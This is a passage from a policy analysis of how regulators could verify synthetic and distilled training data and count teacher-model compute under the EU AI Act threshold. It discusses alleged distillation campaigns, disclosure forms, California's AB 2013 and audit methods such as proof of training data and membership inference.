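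Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges in ten days of June to Zhipu, which used most of them to clean reasoning it had already collected. Zhipu also used Claude to grade answers from another teacher, a different American company's model. Alibaba used Claude to help build its research infrastructure as well as to produce training text.

An auditor applying the European rule would have to sort these uses, because generating private training data counts, cleaning and grading probably do, and evaluating a model doesn't. The prompts may reveal a request's purpose, but the company that received them doesn't necessarily know how the answer was used.

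A log can sometimes come closer to proving training. Anthropic says that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs. Those requests could contain file names, code and settings that tie particular data to a particular student. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but doesn't explain how it knows. It may have learned this from Alibaba's use of Claude for model development, though that is a guess.

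Without such records, the owner can use the logged text to test the suspected student. An exact record helps most in watermark tests. A positive result would support the claim that the student learned from the teacher, but wouldn't prove that every logged answer was used in training.

Usage logs also don't measure how much the training helped. Anthropic says its research found large gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, which makes it plausible that the laboratories benefited. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) argues that policymakers should establish how much distillation contributes before they restrict AI models further. The size of the benefit matters less for the European count than whether the compute contributed at all.

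The strongest reason to use logs is still the token count, which is mostly missing from the public accusations. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total 151 billion tokens. At 20,000 tokens each, which long coding sessions could reach, the total would be about 3 trillion. With the 500-billion-parameter teacher from the earlier example, the compute would be about 1.5% of the European threshold in the first case and 30% in the second. Anthropic could presumably determine the actual count from its own records.

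### Resellers, shared accounts and bought conversations

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so laboratories there have used proxy services, which open large numbers of accounts and resell access. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 accounts at once, with distillation requests mixed with those of unrelated customers. The proxy knows which customer sent each request, but Anthropic's logs show only the proxy's accounts.

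Several developers may use the same proxy. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool, and Anthropic found that some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Assigning all of an account's tokens to one laboratory could therefore overstate that laboratory's total. Some proxies use stolen access keys, in which case the account holder has no connection to the distiller.

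Shared subscriptions cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. Heavy use of one subscription may suggest sharing, but the log records every user under the same account name, and it can't alone show whether a team is collecting training data or writing software.

Bought conversations are the hardest case. Anthropic says SenseTime trained on transcripts from data vendors, which had obtained them from applications and routing services that logged their users' exchanges with Claude. If the original users were asking ordinary questions, their traffic would have looked ordinary, and the sale happened later, outside the teacher's systems. Two developers could also buy the same transcripts, and an auditor would then have to attribute the same generation work to both students.

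MiniMax allegedly went further and set up its own reseller. Anthropic describes a shell company that offers American models but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's, and concludes that its purpose was to collect exchanges for training. The choice of products hints at that purpose, but only the reseller's records could show which conversations it kept and where it sent them.

A distiller can also avoid the owner's logs by downloading a teacher with openly released weights and running it on its own machines. NSA, CISA and FBI list one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, among Moonshot's teachers. OpenAI would have no record of answers generated this way. When a cloud company hosts a closed model, that company may hold some of the relevant records.

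### What a regulator would need

The logs can help an audit only if they still exist when it starts. The agencies' advisory appeared almost two years after the earliest collection it describes, and an audit could start later still. An owner could keep only the account, date, model version and token counts, but deleting the conversations would remove the evidence of what the requests were for. The owner could also store a cryptographic fingerprint of each answer, a short code computed from its text. An auditor with the student's training data could then look for exact matches, though even a small edit to an answer would prevent a match.

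Keeping the full text creates a serious privacy problem, because many of the people in these logs never chose to use the teacher. Anthropic says the requests that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi passed to Claude included names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people. It also published a description of one user who thought they were using Kimi and who, it believed, had links to the Chinese military. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* reports a complaint that the attributions show how easily Anthropic can identify its users. A regulator could reduce the exposure by inspecting samples on the owner's premises and taking away only totals.

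The regulator would also need legal power over a company that isn't under investigation. The Commission can use Article 91 requests to assess a provider's own compliance, but it is less clear that it could use them to obtain a teacher owner's records about a customer. An owner might volunteer the records if it had a grievance, but would have little reason to if it had sold the answers under an ordinary contract. A proxy service outside Europe could refuse to hand over its records.

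Finally, someone independent would have to check the accuser's work. Anthropic competes with the companies it names. It also has a policy interest, since it supports export controls on advanced chips and presents the campaigns as an argument for them. Corroboration from other companies helps, but the American ones also compete with the accused. An auditor could draw a random sample of requests from the logs, including traffic the owner had classed as innocent, and repeat the attribution without seeing the owner's conclusion. The auditor could also run the owner's method on accounts whose real users are known. That would give the missing error rate for naming a developer and show whether a mistake typically moves a few thousand or a few billion tokens from one company's total to another's.

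## What developers must record about synthetic data

The developer of a student model already has most of the facts that outsiders try to reconstruct. To make a synthetic dataset, its engineers choose a teacher model, write prompts, set how many answers to request per prompt and decide which answers to keep. Their software could record all of this automatically. Some people therefore argue that regulators should make developers keep these records as they work, so that nobody has to infer them later from the student's behaviour or a competitor's logs.

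A developer's own records would also fill gaps in the teacher owner's logs, because they could show which answers went into training and cover teachers the developer ran itself.

But a developer may not know the size of a closed teacher model, or which model wrote the text in a dataset it bought. It may also have reasons to leave things out, so someone has to check the records. The records will only help with a compute calculation if regulators ask for the details the calculation needs, which so far they haven't.

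Three current instruments require or invite developers to provide information about synthetic data. The first is the public summary of training content, which developers complete using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The second is the Model Documentation Form, a mostly confidential record in the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The third is a California law, AB 2013, archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws as *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024).

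| | EU public summary | Model Documentation Form | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating model | Name, if it is on the market; otherwise a description | Description of the models and methods used | Not required |
| Number of synthetic tokens | Not required; broad range for all text | Not required; total for all training data | Not required; size of the datasets, in ranges if preferred |
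| Discarded samples | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Compute | Not required | Total for the student, with no separate figure for the teacher | Not required |
| Who sees the answers | Everyone | The AI Office and national authorities, on request; other developers see some items | Everyone |
| Main exemptions | None for open-source models | Open-source models without systemic risk | Systems used only for security, flying aircraft or federal defence |

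### The EU public summary

Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must publish a summary of its training content. Section 2.5 of the summary template covers synthetic data that the provider created, or had created for it, to train the model directly on another model's outputs. The European Commission had distillation in mind, and explained in its notice that information about it may help companies understand how others have used their models and may make the market more competitive.

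The section also covers AI feedback, so a developer has to report a teacher that only graded the student's answers. The annex on counting compute is less clear on this point because it doesn't mention grading. However, the template excludes models that a developer used to clean or enrich data. If Zhipu used Claude to clean reasoning traces, as Anthropic alleges, Section 2.5 wouldn't require Zhipu to report it, even though the compute probably counts.

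A developer has to name each teacher that is on the market and link to that model's own summary if there is one. It describes any other teachers, including its own unreleased models. It doesn't have to state the teacher's size in either case. The Commission asks for a "versioned" name for the student but only a name for the teacher, so a developer might try to give just the name of a model family, which could leave an auditor unsure of the teacher's size.

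Some distilled data may not appear in Section 2.5. Developers report publicly available datasets in another section, which at least helps an auditor identify data whose generation compute doesn't count. Bought conversations, such as the Claude transcripts that SenseTime allegedly used, are a bigger problem. SenseTime could argue that nobody created them on its behalf and report them as private data from third parties. The template requires developers to name such datasets only if they are publicly known. Otherwise a general description is enough, so SenseTime could report machine-generated text without naming Claude.

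The reported size of the training data is also too vague for a compute calculation. For text, a developer ticks one of three ranges: below 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or above 10 trillion. The range covers all text after filtering, so it leaves out discarded samples and doesn't separate synthetic text from the rest. In the earlier 15-trillion-token example, discarded samples determined whether the student crossed the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but the summary would be the same either way.

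The European Commission left these details out deliberately. It says it designed the summary mainly for people with rights to exercise, such as copyright holders, and limited the detail to protect trade secrets. It explicitly chose not to require the exact mix of data sources. A copyright holder may want to know which model produced the data, but has little use for the number of answers the developer threw away.

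The duty applies to open-source models as well as closed ones. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish, and may explain any gaps they can't reasonably fill. The AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer that modifies an existing model has to report only the data it added and the name of the original model. An auditor may therefore have to follow a chain of summaries to find all the synthetic data behind one model. If the original is an older model, its summary may not exist yet.

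### The Model Documentation Form

The confidential form is more useful to an auditor. It is part of the code's transparency chapter, which developers can sign to show how they will meet their documentation duties under the AI Act. Signatories may record the same information in another format. Companies that don't sign the chapter still have those duties, including xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter.

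One box on the form is for synthetic data that "is not publicly accessible" and that the provider created or had someone create for it. This closely matches the test in the counting rule, but there is only one box for the whole model, so a developer with 21 datasets would tick it whether one or all of them were private.

In another field, the developer describes how it obtained and selected its data, including the "models and methods used to generate synthetic data". The European Commission recommends 300 words for the whole field, which must also cover human annotation and any rights to third-party data. A developer could name a few teacher models in that space, but could hardly document the dozens of synthetic datasets that may go into a large model.

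On the form, developers record the amount of training data and the compute used for training. The AI Office can request both to at least two significant figures, along with the hardware time and the method used to estimate compute. National authorities receive less precise figures. A developer that followed the counting rule would include the compute for the teacher model's work in its total, but the form has no separate line for it.

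If a developer forgot to count the discarded samples, its compute total would be too low, but its other figures about the training data could all still be correct. The AI Office could notice the error from the form only if the description of the method revealed it.

Signatories must control the quality of the documentation, protect it from unintended changes and keep old versions for ten years after releasing the model. This could help in an audit that starts years after the data was generated. But the requirement covers only the form, so a developer could delete the logs from which it took the numbers and still keep a correct form for ten years.

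To get the documentation, the AI Office has to request it, state the request's legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what it strictly needs. Officials then have to keep the information confidential. Competitors wouldn't see the answers, which weakens the trade-secret objection to asking for more detail.

The exemption for open-source models is more awkward because it doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The developer of an open model near the threshold therefore has to know the model's total compute before it can tell whether it is exempt. A developer that wrongly leaves out the teacher's share may conclude that it doesn't need the documentation most likely to reveal the mistake. The Commission can still ask for information, but the developer may not have kept any.

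### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 requires much less detail about synthetic data, although it covers more developers. Since 1 January 2026, anyone who offers a generative AI system to the public in California has had to post documentation of its training data online. The law applies to systems released since 2022, including free ones. It has no minimum company size and no general exemption for open-weight models (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

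The documentation must cover 12 topics, the last of which is whether the developer used, or continues to use, "synthetic data generation". A developer may explain what the synthetic data was for, but doesn't have to. It can satisfy this item by answering yes, without naming the teacher model. Other items require the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected and first used them. Those dates could help an auditor choose a reference checkpoint, if the developer gave them for each dataset.

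Developers disagree with some lawyers about whether the law requires that much. According to the law firm ECJ, an early draft required a description of each dataset, but legislators replaced this with a "high-level summary of the datasets". Some developers may claim that one summary for all their datasets is enough. ECJ says this would arguably defeat the purpose of the law, because readers couldn't tell which owner had supplied which dataset.

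The law's definition of synthetic data generation also may not cover distillation. It requires using "seed data" to create artificial data with "some of the statistical characteristics of the seed data". This fits a hospital that makes artificial patient records from real ones, but it fits distillation less well because a teacher model's answers don't usually resemble the questions. A developer could argue that buying a million answers from a competitor's model wasn't synthetic data generation in the legal sense. Californian legislators amended this part of the law in 2025, but the version in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025) has the same item on synthetic data.

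The law is still in force, though xAI has been trying to block it since 29 December 2025. The company claims that California is violating its rights under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It argues that the state is forcing it to speak, taking its trade secrets without compensation and imposing a vague rule. California replies that it wants only general, factual information about a product, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

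A federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI on 4 March 2026. The company appealed, and the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals heard the case on 18 November. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position, but one of them also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision as of 28 November. The decision will address only whether to block the law temporarily, and the constitutional claims will remain open.

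The case could affect any American rule that required more detail. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger other disclosure laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. xAI says that even a partial account of its data sources could help rivals decide what to collect. It would presumably object more strongly to publishing a list of teacher models, prompts and rejection rates. A confidential filing would address part of that objection, since rivals wouldn't see it, but xAI could still argue that the state was compelling it to speak.

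### What developers have published

The first EU summaries varied widely in quality. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for them in January 2026 and found four, for SmolLM3, Apertus, Bielik and Bria. They found none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also assessed a similar document that Microsoft had published with its Phi-4 model but hadn't labelled as the legal summary.

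The researchers scored each document on up to 242 points. For each one, they gave 1 if the information was sufficient, 0.5 if it was partly sufficient and 0 if it was missing or unusable, and then weighted the scores by importance. On transparency about synthetic and other data, the results were:

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 100% |
| Bielik | SpeakLeash | 100% |
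| Bria | Bria AI | 100% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 60% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 9% |

Hugging Face lost points because it left out the field for teacher models that are on the market and put the information in the next field, which is for those that aren't. A person could work out what had happened, but software collecting teacher names from many summaries might get it wrong. Microsoft's document lacked whole sections, and the company answered one question about training data by saying that it follows the law on personal information.

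A developer that used no synthetic data could score 100% by saying so, because Blankvoort and colleagues didn't penalise developers for skipping fields that didn't apply. Bria AI, for instance, described training only on licensed data. The scores measure how well each developer completed the template, and even a perfect summary would lack token counts and compute. One researcher scored each document and another checked the result, so the scores don't come from two independent assessments.

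OpenAI has since published EU summaries. For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI ticked the range above 10 trillion text tokens and described a mixture of public data, data from partners, synthetic data and human-generated text. It had described the text behind GPT-5.5 in nearly the same words, and its summary for GPT-5.2 has the same description and range. These entries don't show whether synthetic data made up 1% or 50% of the text, or whether its share changed between models.

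The Californian statements are similarly general. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers the company's systems as a group. It lists other sources and adds, "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." The law firm Goodwin (2026) compared this statement with Anthropic's and found that Anthropic gave more explanation for each item, but that neither company identified specific datasets.

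Inflection AI, a smaller developer, was slightly more specific. Its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) says that the company's proprietary datasets include some "generated using synthetic distilled data". The entry, which covers the data's sources and owners, appears to acknowledge distillation but does not name the teacher model. An auditor would know to ask about distillation but would need another way to identify the teacher.

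### More detailed voluntary disclosure

Developers sometimes reveal much more in research papers than in legal documents. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes about 50 types of synthetic dataset, totaling roughly 400 billion tokens, and identifies OpenAI's GPT-4o as a teacher. Microsoft was therefore able to supply the kind of information missing from its data summary. But the paper alone isn't enough to calculate the generation compute, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size.

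Some developers release the data itself. Nvidia's post-training dataset for its Llama-Nemotron models labels examples with the model that generated them, so anyone can count the examples from each teacher. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models. An auditor could use these releases to count the tokens the developer kept, and would also have the reference checkpoints that outsiders usually lack. Discarded samples would still be missing unless the developer published them too.

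However, the European rule exempts publicly accessible data, so the best public documentation describes generation work that may not count. Developers have to disclose much less about private datasets.

### From datasheets to a record of compute

The idea of a standard form for datasets is older than these laws. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposed that every dataset come with answers to a set of questions, much as an electronic component comes with a sheet of its properties. The questions cover why and how people made the dataset, what it contains, how they cleaned it and what others should use it for. Model cards similarly describe a model's uses and limits.

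Voluntary documentation has been patchy. Blankvoort and colleagues cite a study by Liang and colleagues, who analysed 32,111 documentation pages on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found that only 44.2% of models had a model card. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where AI datasets come from, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023 and found that popular hosting sites often omitted the licence or gave the wrong one. If developers lose track of licences even though doing so can expose them to a lawsuit, they are unlikely to keep careful counts of rejected samples unless required to.

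Industry standards come closer to what an auditor needs. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, proposed provenance standards in 2023 that cover a dataset's lineage, source, generation date and generation method. These would let a buyer trace a synthetic dataset back to the data behind it. But a buyer wants to know whether the dataset is safe and legal to use, and rarely needs to know how many FLOP it took to make.

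A lineage record for compute would keep the useful parts of these forms and add the missing numbers. In this invented example, a developer asks a teacher model to rewrite science web pages as textbook passages. The developer generates four versions of each passage and keeps the best one.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Science rewrites, version 2 |
| Generator and version | Teacher M, release of 12 January 2026, run on the developer's own machines |
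| Parameters | 400 billion in total, 40 billion active for each token |
| Prompts | 1 billion, with an average of 1,500 tokens; full text stored |
| Prompt processing | Once per prompt, then reused for all four samples |
| Samples generated | 4 billion, with an average of 1,000 tokens, including any reasoning |
| Samples kept | 1 billion, with an average of 1,000 tokens |
| Selection | A dense model with 8 billion parameters read each sample once, without the prompt |
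| Abandoned runs | One trial of 20 billion tokens; the prompt produced unusable text and the developer kept none of it |
| Hardware for generation | 610,000 chip-hours, peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, 20% average utilisation |
| Dates | Generated 2 February to 20 March 2026; first used in training 6 April 2026 |
| Public status | Private when training began; not published since |
| Parent datasets | Science pages, version 5 (public web pages); worked examples, version 1 (private synthetic data with its own record) |
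| Students | Student K, version 1 |

The auditor first counts the tokens that the teacher processed. The prompts come to 1.5 × 10^12 tokens and the samples to 4 × 10^12, for a total of 5.5 × 10^12. At two FLOP per active parameter for each token, generation took

2 × (4 × 10^10) × (5.5 × 10^12) = 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The model that chose the best samples read 4 × 10^12 tokens, which took

2 × (8 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^12) = 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP

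Together, these come to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 5% of the European threshold. The record lists selection separately, so the auditor can subtract it if the Commission decides it doesn't count. The auditor can also estimate the generation compute from the hardware entry. Multiplying 610,000 chip-hours by 3,600 seconds per hour, the peak speed and the utilisation also gives 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

Leaving out a single field can change the result considerably. An auditor who knew only the number of kept tokens would calculate 8 × 10^22 FLOP for generation, less than a fifth of the correct figure. Using the teacher's total parameters instead of its active ones would give 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times too much. The line on prompt processing also matters, because generation would have taken 8 × 10^23 FLOP if the software had processed each prompt again for every sample.

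The other entries help the auditor decide what to include. The dates and public status show that the data were private when the developer used them. The reason for abandoning the trial run, which took 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, supports leaving it out as a failed experiment. The worked examples are synthetic, so the compute used to generate them probably counts too. The auditor would take that figure from the examples' own record and add it only once, even if the developer had used the examples to make several datasets for Student K.

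If the teacher were a closed model from another company, the developer would have to leave the parameters and hardware blank. It could still record the exact model version and the number of tokens it was billed for, including any hidden reasoning tokens. The teacher's owner could then give the regulator the compute per token in confidence, and the regulator could multiply the two figures without showing either company the other's.

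## Checking whether a developer's records are true

Developers write their own lineage records, so a developer can leave out a dataset to stay below the European threshold or to hide that it distilled a competitor's model. A record with a missing entry looks the same as a complete one. Supporters of documentation reply that regulators can check the records. There are at least six ways to do so, but three of them can catch only one kind of error.

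A developer can misdescribe a dataset in its records, for instance by calling a million bought answers "licensed text" or by understating how many samples it discarded, or it can omit the dataset altogether. An auditor can check a description by looking for evidence that it is right. An omitted dataset has no entry to check, so the auditor has to start with evidence from outside the records, such as from the model, the hardware or an employee, and see whether the records account for it.

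| Check | Can it catch a misdescribed dataset? | Can it catch an omitted dataset? |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running parts of the training | No, if the developer handed over the real text | Yes, unless the dataset is small |
| Membership inference | No | Sometimes, if the auditor already has the questions |
| Machine-text detectors | Sometimes | No |
| Comparing compute estimates | Only large errors in the counts | Only if it is large and the developer generated it on hardware it reported |
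| Whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Formal requests and evaluations | Yes, if other documents contradict the record | Sometimes, through direct questions or tests of the model |

### Re-running parts of the training

An auditor could confirm a list of training data by repeating the whole training run, but that would take as much compute as the original. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a method that needs less compute, called proof of training data. The developer gives the auditor the data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints saved during training, and the auditor tests whether they are consistent with each other.

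The developer has to commit to its data before training. For each example, it computes a hash, a short code that changes completely if the example changes at all. It combines these hashes with a random number and hashes the result to get a seed, which fixes the model's starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one example would change the seed and reshuffle the whole dataset, so a developer can't train on one dataset and later construct another that fits the same checkpoints.

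The auditor then checks each checkpoint against the segment of data that the model had supposedly just read. This works because models briefly overfit to recent text. For an example d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define memorisation as

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out examples) − (loss on d)

Suppose the average held-out loss falls from 3.20 to 3.18 between two checkpoints, while the loss on d falls from 3.21 to 3.10. M rises from −0.01 to 0.08, which suggests that the model was trained on d between those checkpoints. One example is weak evidence, so the auditor samples many from the segment and counts how many have a rise in M greater than the median for the whole training set. If the segment were the wrong one, about half would. The probability that 65 or more out of 100 would do so by chance is about 0.2%.

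A similar comparison puts an upper limit on how much of the declared data the developer could have skipped. The auditor picks a low cut-off, such as one that 10% of held-out examples fall below. If only 3% of the segment's examples fall below it, the developer skipped at most about 3/10, or 30%, of the segment.

In the last step, the auditor repeats parts of the training run. It measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints, then selects the segments that look unusual and a few others at random. It retrains each segment from the preceding checkpoint and checks that the result is close to the next saved checkpoint. Hardware noise prevents an exact match, so the auditor has to allow some tolerance.

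Choi and colleagues tested the method on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens. They tried several ways of cheating. When they joined checkpoints from two training runs to hide what the second model had learned earlier, the weights changed abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no sign of having memorised the earlier data. When they faked checkpoints by averaging two real ones, the memorisation test detected the fakes using only 1% of the data. The test for skipped data could distinguish honest segments even from those missing only 5% of their data.

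Undeclared data is harder to find, because the auditor can't measure memorisation of examples it doesn't have. Choi and colleagues added data to a single segment, either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more data in the form of code. The memorisation test detected neither addition. But the weights changed unusually much in that segment, and retraining the segment on the declared data alone gave a clearly different result.

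If a developer spread the extra data over the whole run so that no segment stood out, almost any segment the auditor retrained would show a mismatch. In the earlier example of a student trained on 15 trillion tokens, the teacher's text made up about 7% of the data, similar to the 5% of code in the experiment. If the method works as well on large models, an auditor should be able to catch an omission of that size. A million reasoning traces of 5,000 tokens each would make up only 0.03%, and Choi and colleagues say that their defences would miss a modest amount of data confined to a few segments. For compute reporting, at least, such small omissions matter less than large ones.

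For a developer hiding training data, leaving out a whole stage of training is riskier than mixing undeclared examples into the declared data. The declared checkpoints must end at the released model, so a hidden round of fine-tuning would leave a gap between the last declared checkpoint and the released weights.

Testing 1% of the examples takes about 1.3% of the compute used for training. The auditor needs four sets of loss calculations, each on 1% of the data, and calculating a loss takes about a third as much compute as a training step. For a model at the European threshold, that comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The GPT-2 run had 18 equal segments, so retraining one would add another 5.6%, though saving checkpoints more often would reduce this.

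These experiments were tiny compared with commercial training runs. By the usual formula, the GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 1.5 million times less than the European threshold. Choi and colleagues also examined public checkpoints of the Pythia models, with up to one billion parameters, and found that the memorisation effect was clearer in larger models. The effect was weaker near the end of training, when the steps are smaller, which could be a problem if a developer saved its distilled data for the final stage.

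The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the developer can't commit in advance to data that the model will produce during training. It would therefore miss much of the training in which a teacher grades a student's answers. The method hasn't been proven secure either. A developer might, for example, secretly lower the learning rate to disguise the effect of extra data. Choi and colleagues call their tests an opening proposal and expect others to look for ways to break them.

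Even a perfect proof would show only which text the student was trained on. If a developer declared a teacher's answers but labelled them as human writing, every test would pass, because the student did train on that text. The proof also would not cover samples the developer threw away before training. It helps an auditor catch misdescribed data only indirectly, by confirming that the declared corpus is the one used in training and is therefore worth examining by other means.

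A more ambitious proposal by Shavit would have AI chips log their own activity for regulators to inspect. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) say such a system could detect both under-reported and undeclared training runs. But the technology didn't yet exist, and it would need cooperation from governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers around the world.

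### Testing for particular questions

An auditor without a developer's checkpoints can still check whether the student trained on particular material. Membership inference, one way to do this, usually requires the exact training text. An auditor investigating distillation may have only the questions, for instance from a public collection or a teacher's usage logs. Asking the teacher those questions again may not reproduce the training text, because the same teacher can answer a question differently each time.

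Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, look at how confidently the student answers. They found that distilled models tend to choose words with near certainty when they have seen a question in training, and hesitate more often when they haven't. In their test, the student writes an answer by always choosing its most likely next token, and the auditor records the probability p of each of the first 300 tokens. The score is the average of

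(1 − p)^0.6

over all tokens with a probability below 1. A low score suggests that the question was in the training data. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.90. The score is 0.13. With 0.99, 0.90 and 0.50, it is 0.32. The exponent gives small hesitations more weight than a plain average would.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen models on 80% of the questions in each of three distillation datasets, then tried to distinguish these from the remaining 20%. These are the AUC values, where 0.5 is guessing:

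| Student's starting model | S1 | LIMO | S1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 14 billion parameters | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 32 billion parameters | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Seven older tests, which measure the probability of the question instead of the answer, scored between 0.43 and 0.57. The new test is much better on S1, but only slightly better than guessing on some other students. In the best case, it identified 47% of the questions used in training while wrongly flagging 1% of the others.

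Even that would mislead an auditor who searched too widely. Suppose a developer trained on 1,000 questions, and the auditor tests 100,000 that include them. The test would correctly flag about 470 and wrongly flag about 990, so about two in three flags would be wrong. The test would work better if the auditor already suspected a particular account. If the auditor tested 1,000 questions from that account and the test flagged 470, rather than the ten or so expected by chance, the student had almost certainly trained on many of them.

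The auditor would first have to know what results to expect by chance. Zhang and colleagues had a comparison group because they set aside questions of the same kind before training, but an outside auditor has no such group. If the auditor's comparison questions are easier, newer or on different topics, the student's confidence may differ for those reasons alone, which is one reason membership tests on large models are contested. The standard remedy is to train comparison models with and without the suspected data. Zhang and colleagues note that this is often impractical for large language models because it costs too much and outsiders don't know what else was in the training data.

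Memorisation may also fade in large models. In the GPT-2 experiments, Choi and colleagues found that memorisation of a segment peaked just after the model was trained on it, then faded. An auditor who has only the finished model may be looking for text that appeared once in training, trillions of tokens earlier. Zhang and colleagues tested student models straight after fine-tuning on small datasets, including versions of S1 with 600 to 800 examples, so their results don't show that the method would find a dataset large enough to affect a compute total.

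A positive result would help expose an omission, but it wouldn't identify the teacher, because many developers use the same public maths questions with answers from different models or from people. An auditor would still need a behavioural test, a watermark or the training data to find out whose answers the developer used.

### Looking for machine-written text in the declared data

If a developer hands over its training data, an auditor can search it for model output that the developer has described as something else. An auditor who has a model owner's watermark key can find watermarked text from that owner's models. A general machine-text detector relies on writing patterns, so it can cover many models, but it usually can't identify which one wrote a passage.

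No detector is accurate enough to trust on every passage in a huge collection. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag 150 billion tokens in a 15-trillion-token corpus written entirely by people. An auditor who knows the detector's error rates can correct for this when estimating the total:

machine-written share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

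Suppose a detector finds 90% of machine-written passages, wrongly flags 1% of human ones, and flags 7% of the corpus. The estimated machine-written share is 0.06 / 0.89, or 6.7%, which is about one trillion tokens. But if the detector wrongly flags 3% of human passages in this corpus, the estimate falls to 4.6%, or about 690 billion tokens. A detector that its maker tested on news articles might easily be off by that much on forum posts or translated web pages. The auditor could reduce this uncertainty by measuring the false-positive rate on pages from the same websites that were written before language models were common.

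Error rates also depend on the length and type of text. Watermark tests do worse on short passages and on code, and general detectors may too. An auditor who used one detection rate for a whole corpus could therefore seriously underestimate how much of its code or short answers is synthetic.

Machine-written text in a dataset may have come from ordinary web pages that the developer collected in good faith, so finding it doesn't prove that the developer misdescribed its data. The finding is suspicious if the developer claimed that the dataset was human-written or predated language models, or if the text matches answers in a teacher model's logs. Even an accurate detector can't find text in a dataset that the developer didn't hand over.

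### Comparing estimates of compute

Erben and colleagues recommend asking a developer for two estimates of its training compute, one based on the number of parameters and training tokens and one based on hardware use. When developers publish the details, the two estimates usually agree to within a factor of two. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance.

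That is a loose test for synthetic data. In the earlier example, training the student takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the teacher ran on the same machines and the developer kept all its output, the hardware estimate would be 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1.16 times the training figure. If the developer kept one token in ten, the estimate would be 1.63 × 10^25 FLOP, or 2.6 times the training figure. An auditor might ask for an explanation, but the gap would be far less than tenfold, even though the model had crossed the threshold.

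If the developer ran the teacher on other machines that it didn't report, or bought the answers, the two estimates would still agree, but both would leave out the teacher's compute. The auditor would also struggle to detect synthetic tokens missing from the training total, since removing one trillion of 15 trillion tokens lowers the parameter-based estimate by only 7%. Honest estimates made with different methods can differ by almost as much. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues' simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

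A dishonest developer can also adjust one figure to match the other. Language-model training typically uses 20% to 60% of a chip's peak speed, so a developer that reached 50% could plausibly claim 20%, which would reduce the hardware estimate by a factor of 2.5. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't detect fraudulent reporting, because the developer supplies the numbers. Regulators could add a third estimate based on energy use, but the developer would usually supply that too.

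Cloud companies can provide more independent evidence. They already keep billing and performance data, which would put an upper limit on how much computation a customer could have done. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could also distinguish large training runs from other work, partly by looking for thousands of chips on a very fast network. Generating synthetic data doesn't need such a network, so it might look like running a model for ordinary customers.

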